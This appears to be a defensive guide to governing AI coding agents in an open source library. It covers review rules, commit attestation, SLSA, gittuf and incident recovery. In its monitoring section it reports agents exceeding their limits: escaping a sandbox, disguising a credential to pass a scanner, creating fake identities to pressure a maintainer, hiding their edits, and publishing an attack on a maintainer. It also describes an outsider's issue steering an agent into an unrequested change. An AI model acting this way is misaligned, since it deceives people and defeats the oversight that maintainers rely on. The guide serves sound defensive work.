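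In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on some Linux servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later while investigating why logins took about half a second too long. Many people suspect the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, though nobody has proved it.

The case shows how project discussion can change who reviews code, although no coding agent was involved. The complaints contained no exploit or false technical claim, so a prompt injection detector would have had nothing to detect. An agent could now write such complaints and a steady supply of helpful patches for very little money.

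The backdoor also got around ordinary code review. Its main part was in binary files that reviewers can't read and that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the release archives, not in the Git repository. Ghostcommit likewise relied on reviewers skipping an image. The library's maintainers should therefore put binary files on the protected list and require an explanation of how to regenerate each one. They should also build releases only from the repository.

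A long record of good patches doesn't prove that a contributor is honest, so changes from trusted accounts need review too. A maintainer who feels pressed to merge should be able to point to a written rule, which is easier than arguing with each impatient commenter.

### Four merge rules

The person who asked for a change should not be its only approver. They already want the patch to work, and if an outsider's issue misled them when they assigned the agent, it may mislead them again during review. GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests, but the fixing agent's pull requests appear under a bot's name, so the requester's approval normally counts. The maintainers can add a required check that looks up who assigned the agent and fails until a different maintainer has approved. This is difficult for a project with only one active maintainer. That maintainer can wait a day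 and reread the patch, but this is a much weaker safeguard, and changes to protected files justify asking someone from a related project to review them.

A new push should cancel earlier approval. Agents often respond to a review with another commit, so without this rule the merged version may routinely differ from the one a person approved. GitHub has a setting for this. Repeated approvals add to reviewers' fatigue, but maintainers can reduce it by letting the agent finish all its revisions before they review again, and by reading only what changed since the version they last approved.

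An agent's approval should not count toward merging a change, because an outsider can keep revising a change and testing it on a copy of the library's review agent until the copy approves. Requiring approval from a code owner, and listing only people as code owners, enforces this rule even if bots can submit approvals. Some companies let AI approve routine changes, and He and colleagues describe one that started to. That may be reasonable for spelling corrections where every author is an employee. A public library would save little time this way, because a person can review such changes quickly. An agent's objection, however, should block a merge until a maintainer has answered it.

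The write job should attach a copy of everything from the issue that went into the prompt, displayed as source, along with any images, because the issue page may now show something different from what the agent saw. This text could sway a person as well as a model, so the reviewer should first read the diff and compare it with the maintainer's request. The raw text is then most useful for explaining changes that the request doesn't account for.

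### One patch through the checks

Suppose the lead maintainer assigns the fixing agent to replace the crash on empty configuration files with a clear error message. The agent also reads the outsider's issue, because the issue describes which files cause the crash. The agent then opens a pull request that changes 30 lines in the code that reads configuration files and adds one test.

The patch touches no protected file. The existing tests pass, and the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The static analyser and the secret scanner find nothing. The review agent, working from the diff and the lead maintainer's sentence, suggests a better name for a variable and raises no other concern. The lead maintainer sees that an empty file now produces an error message and approves the patch.

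Under the first rule, that isn't enough. A second maintainer reads the diff and notices that the library returns its default settings for a file containing only comments, instead of producing the error. No test covers such a file, and the request didn't mention one. As with empty files, the defaults could remove a program's access restrictions.

The second maintainer opens the issue's raw text to see where the change came from. The outsider had suggested, in visible text near the end, that files with only comments should "just use the defaults". The suggestion may be innocent, but the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether it is, because it changes what the library does and no maintainer asked for it.

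The second maintainer asks that both cases produce an error and that each have a test. The agent pushes a new commit, which cancels the lead maintainer's approval and restarts the checks. The second maintainer reads the few lines that changed, confirms that both tests fail on the old code, and approves the new commit. The review agent has also submitted an approval, which doesn't count under the merge rule.

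## Attributing, monitoring and undoing agent commits

Suppose the library merges the corrected patch, and six months later a user reports that it broke their program's access checks. The maintainers want to know whether an outsider's text influenced the change and what else the agent wrote at that time. Git's history is little help, because anyone can put any name on a commit, and the history doesn't include the prompt, the model or the approval.

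### What to record about each commit

The record of an agent's commit should cover the agent, the request, what the agent read, and how the change got through review. Some of this can go in trailers, which are name-value lines at the end of a commit message, such as `Co-authored-by`.

| Entry | For the library's patch | Who supplies it | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | The fixing agent, with the versions of its program and model | The workflow's settings | Trailer |
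| Request | The lead maintainer's account | GitHub's event record | Trailer |
| Run | The number of the workflow run | GitHub | Trailer |
| Inputs | The starting commit, the issue's raw text, instruction files, anything the agent fetched | The workflow and the gateway | Saved file, with its hash in a trailer |
| Checks | Each result on the final commit | GitHub | Signed statement |
| Approver | The second maintainer, and the exact commit approved | GitHub's review record | Signed statement |

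The model should not supply any of these entries, because an outsider's text could lead it to write a trailer crediting a maintainer with a review that never happened. The write job should delete any trailers from the model's message and add its own.

Trailers can't hold the last two entries, because the checks and the review happen after the commit exists, and editing its message would change its hash. The library needs a separate statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash and the results and is signed by the job that collected them. GitHub's squash merge option combines a pull request's commits into a new one with a new hash, so the attestation should include both the hash that the maintainer approved and the one that reached the default branch. It should also show whether the approver was a person, because GitHub now lets Copilot's code review approve pull requests.

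GitHub deletes workflow logs after 90 days by default, so a record that only links to them becomes useless after that. The maintainers should save the relevant logs privately, after removing any secrets. gitvow, a small open source tool, stores its record in a Git note attached to the commit. The note lists the agent's stated plan, the tools it used and the files it touched. The stated plan is the weakest evidence of the three because it comes from the model.

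Copilot already provides part of this record. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and a trailer links to the session logs. Copilot has also signed its commits since April (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). The signature covers the commit message, including its trailers, but proves only that the key's holder signed them.

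Before that change, safnet (2025), a developer's blog, showed how easily someone could impersonate Copilot by copying the committer details from one of its real commits. The fake commit had no "Verified" badge, but neither did genuine Copilot commits at the time, so the missing badge couldn't have exposed it.

A separate account for each agent makes its writes easier to find. The library's agents share `github-actions[bot]`, but giving each one its own GitHub App would bring back the stored keys and immediate test runs that the standard token avoids. For three agents, the run number in each commit's trailer is probably enough, as long as the write job also logs labels and comments, which have no trailers. A maintainer's personal account is the worst choice, because nobody could tell the agent's writes from the person's.

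### The SLSA source track

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security standard that lets a project show users how it produced its software. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for source code.

| Level | What it requires | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | Each version has an exact identity |
| 2 | A preserved history, and signed evidence from the platform of how each new version came about | Who changed the branch, and when |
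| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the project's declared rules | The declared rules, such as required tests, applied to this change |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted people on every change to a protected branch | No single person or agent made the change alone |

To preserve the history, the platform has to keep version tags from moving and block force pushes, which replace a branch's existing commits. The claims cover only commits made after the project adopts the level. If an administrator switches off a rule for a single push, the project has to restart its claim for that rule from a later version.

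Only people count towards level 4, so a patch that the fixing agent uploads needs two human reviewers. The library's merge rule falls slightly short of level 4 because only the second maintainer approved the final commit, and the lead maintainer would have to approve it too.

SLSA lets a project exempt a "trusted robot", such as the dependency updater Dependabot. It defines this as a robot whose identity and code nobody can unilaterally influence. The library should not exempt the fixing agent, even though it might technically meet this definition. An outsider can't edit the agent's program, but the outsider's issue can still change what the agent writes.

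A high level is evidence only about the process, so a malicious patch that fooled two reviewers would still qualify for level 4. The hosting platform supplies this evidence, so users have to trust the platform and whoever administers the project there.

### gittuf

Nesbitt (2026), in *gittuf a signed log for git refs*, notes that branch protection is a setting in the platform's database, not part of a cloned repository, and that an administrator can turn it off just long enough for one push. In June 2018 an attacker used a leaked password to take over the GitHub organisation of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, and pushed code meant to delete users' files. The code stayed at the head of the main branches for eight to ten hours. Branch protection could not have stopped the attacker, who had the administrator role that controls it.

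gittuf adds a signed log that people can check without trusting the platform. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, describe how it works:

1. The project's owners sign a policy that states which keys may change which branches, tags and files, and how many of those keys must agree.
2. Whoever pushes a change, whether a person or a bot, adds a signed entry to a log inside the repository. The entry contains the branch, the new commit and the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed.
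3. Anyone with a copy of the repository can check each entry against the policy in force at the time.

Reviewers sign approvals separately. Each approval contains the branch's name, its commit before the change, and a hash of all the files after the change. The approval therefore covers only that change, and nobody can reuse it later to move the branch back to an old version.

For the library, the policy could let the fixing agent's key create branches with one prefix and require two maintainers' keys for changes to the default branch. If a thief used the agent's key to push to the default branch and GitHub accepted the push, anyone running gittuf would still detect the violation, but other people wouldn't.

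Yelgundhalli and colleagues found that the checks added less than 4% to storage and took under 0.59 seconds per push on repositories as large as those of Git and Kubernetes. Convenience is the bigger obstacle, because GitHub's merge button doesn't sign log entries. A gittuf App can record approvals made on GitHub, but Nesbitt notes that the merge still comes from a platform without a key in the policy. The Open Source Security Foundation's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) reports that gittuf moved from the foundation's sandbox to its incubating stage in June 2025.

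Library maintainers who merge on GitHub's website could reasonably begin with SLSA's history rules and add gittuf if they are worried about a stolen administrator account. Either way, they would need to keep their own record of the agent's inputs, because neither system requires one.

### Rules on disclosing AI authorship

The library can keep a full record of its own agents, but for an outsider's pull request it depends on the contributor to disclose agent use. The Linux kernel introduced a written rule on AI-generated code with version 7.0. The rule grew out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids agents to add the `Signed-off-by` trailer, with which a contributor certifies the right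 to submit the code. The human submitter must review all the generated code, add the trailer and take full responsibility.

The page also included a request for contributors to list the agent and model version in an `Assisted-by` trailer. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming products gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. A September copy of the Linux kernel documentation has the shorter form.

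That is sensible for a project mainly concerned with who answers for a patch, but the model's version is more useful for tracing an incident. If the library's maintainers learn that one version is vulnerable to a certain attack, they will want to find every commit that version wrote. They should therefore record the version their own agents use, even if they ask outside contributors only whether they used AI.

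A disclosure rule works only if contributors follow it. Vaughan (2026), in *AgenTag and Open-World Agent Attribution*, notes that contributors can easily strip disclosure trailers and apply them inconsistently. The paper describes AgenTag, a system that tries to identify the agent behind a pull request from traces in its text and code. Such a guess might justify asking the contributor about it, but it should not be recorded alongside facts that the platform has checked.

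### Incidents without an attacker

Maintainers also need to monitor agents that nobody has attacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI was testing internally on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit results as a pull request. The sandbox blocked outside access, but after about an hour the model found a vulnerability in it and opened a pull request on the public repository.

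The model followed a genuine contribution guide, which contained no malicious instructions for a detector to find. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another run, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, though OpenAI gives no rates. OpenAI judged the failures they missed to be low in severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, if it hadn't timed out.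 That may be a minor problem on a disposable machine, but it could destroy unsaved work on a maintainer's laptop.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found more serious behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

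In the worst case, an agent tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a real open source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code. Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, faced similar pressure.

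AISI's test conditions were unusual because it allowed internet access, switched off the vendors' filters against cyber misuse and did not forbid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, though this can't explain all of the behaviour. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, but that rate is a poor guide to how an agent with one assigned bug and a firewall would behave. The library's maintainers are more likely to meet such an agent as the author of a pull request than to run one themselves.

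The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation and is now adding it.

An agent can also harm a maintainer without changing the code. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Willison (2026) reports that it answered an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh, the maintainer who closed it, explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a person who can demonstrate an understanding of the change. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

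The agent's operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the statement with his own analysis. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and described giving the agent brief replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent could edit the file that defined its personality, and the operator did not know when a line telling it not to back down was added. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

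Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. Nobody can check these estimates properly, because the operator is anonymous and the only activity logs available are those on GitHub.

### Signs to watch for

The maintainers can look for a few general signs in the agents' activity.

| Sign | Example in the library | Possible innocent cause |
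|---|---|---|
| A write outside the task | The fixing agent changes code unrelated to its assigned bug | Two bugs have the same cause |
| A new account or credential | A new key or administrator appears during a run | A maintainer added it for another purpose |
| An edit to a workflow or instruction file | A patch for empty configuration files also changes AGENTS.md | The fix changes how to run the tests |
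| Unusual volume | The triage agent adds 200 labels in an hour | Someone imported a backlog of issues |

They can also compare the write job's log with the activity on GitHub. Every agent write should match a request that the write job carried out. A write without a match suggests that someone is using a token outside that job and justifies stopping the agents immediately. The log should be stored where the agents can't edit it.

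For most of these signs, the monitor should pause the agent and let a maintainer decide whether to continue. A pause delays a label or a patch by a few hours, which does the library little harm. Some pauses will be unnecessary. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less. Monitoring can't replace review, because a subtle vulnerability in an otherwise ordinary patch shows none of these signs.

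### Recovering from a bad commit

Suppose a merged patch from the fixing agent turns out to print the library's release credential in a public build log, and the maintainers have already published a version containing the patch. A revert adds a commit that undoes the change, but the credential is still in the log and any saved copies, and it works until the maintainers cancel it. The published version is also still on users' machines.

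Reverting a commit on the main branch also does not move version tags back or protect secrets that have already been exposed. Nesbitt describes a March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a workflow component that about 23,000 repositories used. The attacker used a leaked token to move almost all of the component's version tags to a malicious commit. Projects that installed it by tag then ran code that printed their secrets in build logs.

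The library should therefore take these steps in order:

1. Stop the agent. Disable its workflow, cancel runs that are in progress or waiting, and pause the other agents, which may read what it wrote. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Save the logs and copies of suspicious items before anyone deletes them.
2. Revoke the credentials. The job's standard token expires by itself, but the release credential and the model key don't. Replace everything that the affected jobs could read, then test that each old credential fails, because Cline's staff deleted the wrong token. Remove any unfamiliar keys, Apps and administrators too, since the attacker in the Gentoo case added extra administrator accounts.
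3. Find every write. Use the run numbers to list each commit, branch, tag, comment and label from the affected runs, then search the record for other runs that read the same issue. AISI started from one malicious pull request, reviewed all 122 runs and found problems in ten.
4. Revert the changes. A person should write the reverting commit and return any moved tags to their original commits. Rewriting the history instead would change the hash of every later commit and could break projects that had pinned one. SLSA allows projects to remove history only for legal or privacy reasons. With gittuf, the maintainers can also add a signed entry that marks a bad push as revoked.
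5. Check caches and releases. Delete every cache entry saved since the first bad run. Withdraw the affected version, build a clean one on a fresh machine and publish it under a new number. Then publish an advisory that lists the bad version, so that users and automatic scanners can find it.
6. Remove the planted text. Delete the outsider's instructions from issues, comments, instruction files and any memory that the agents saved. Closing an issue or hiding a comment leaves the text readable.

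The last step can wait while the library's own agents are off, but other people's agents may still read the text. If the text could affect those agents, the maintainers should save a private copy and delete the original immediately. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub telling others how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.
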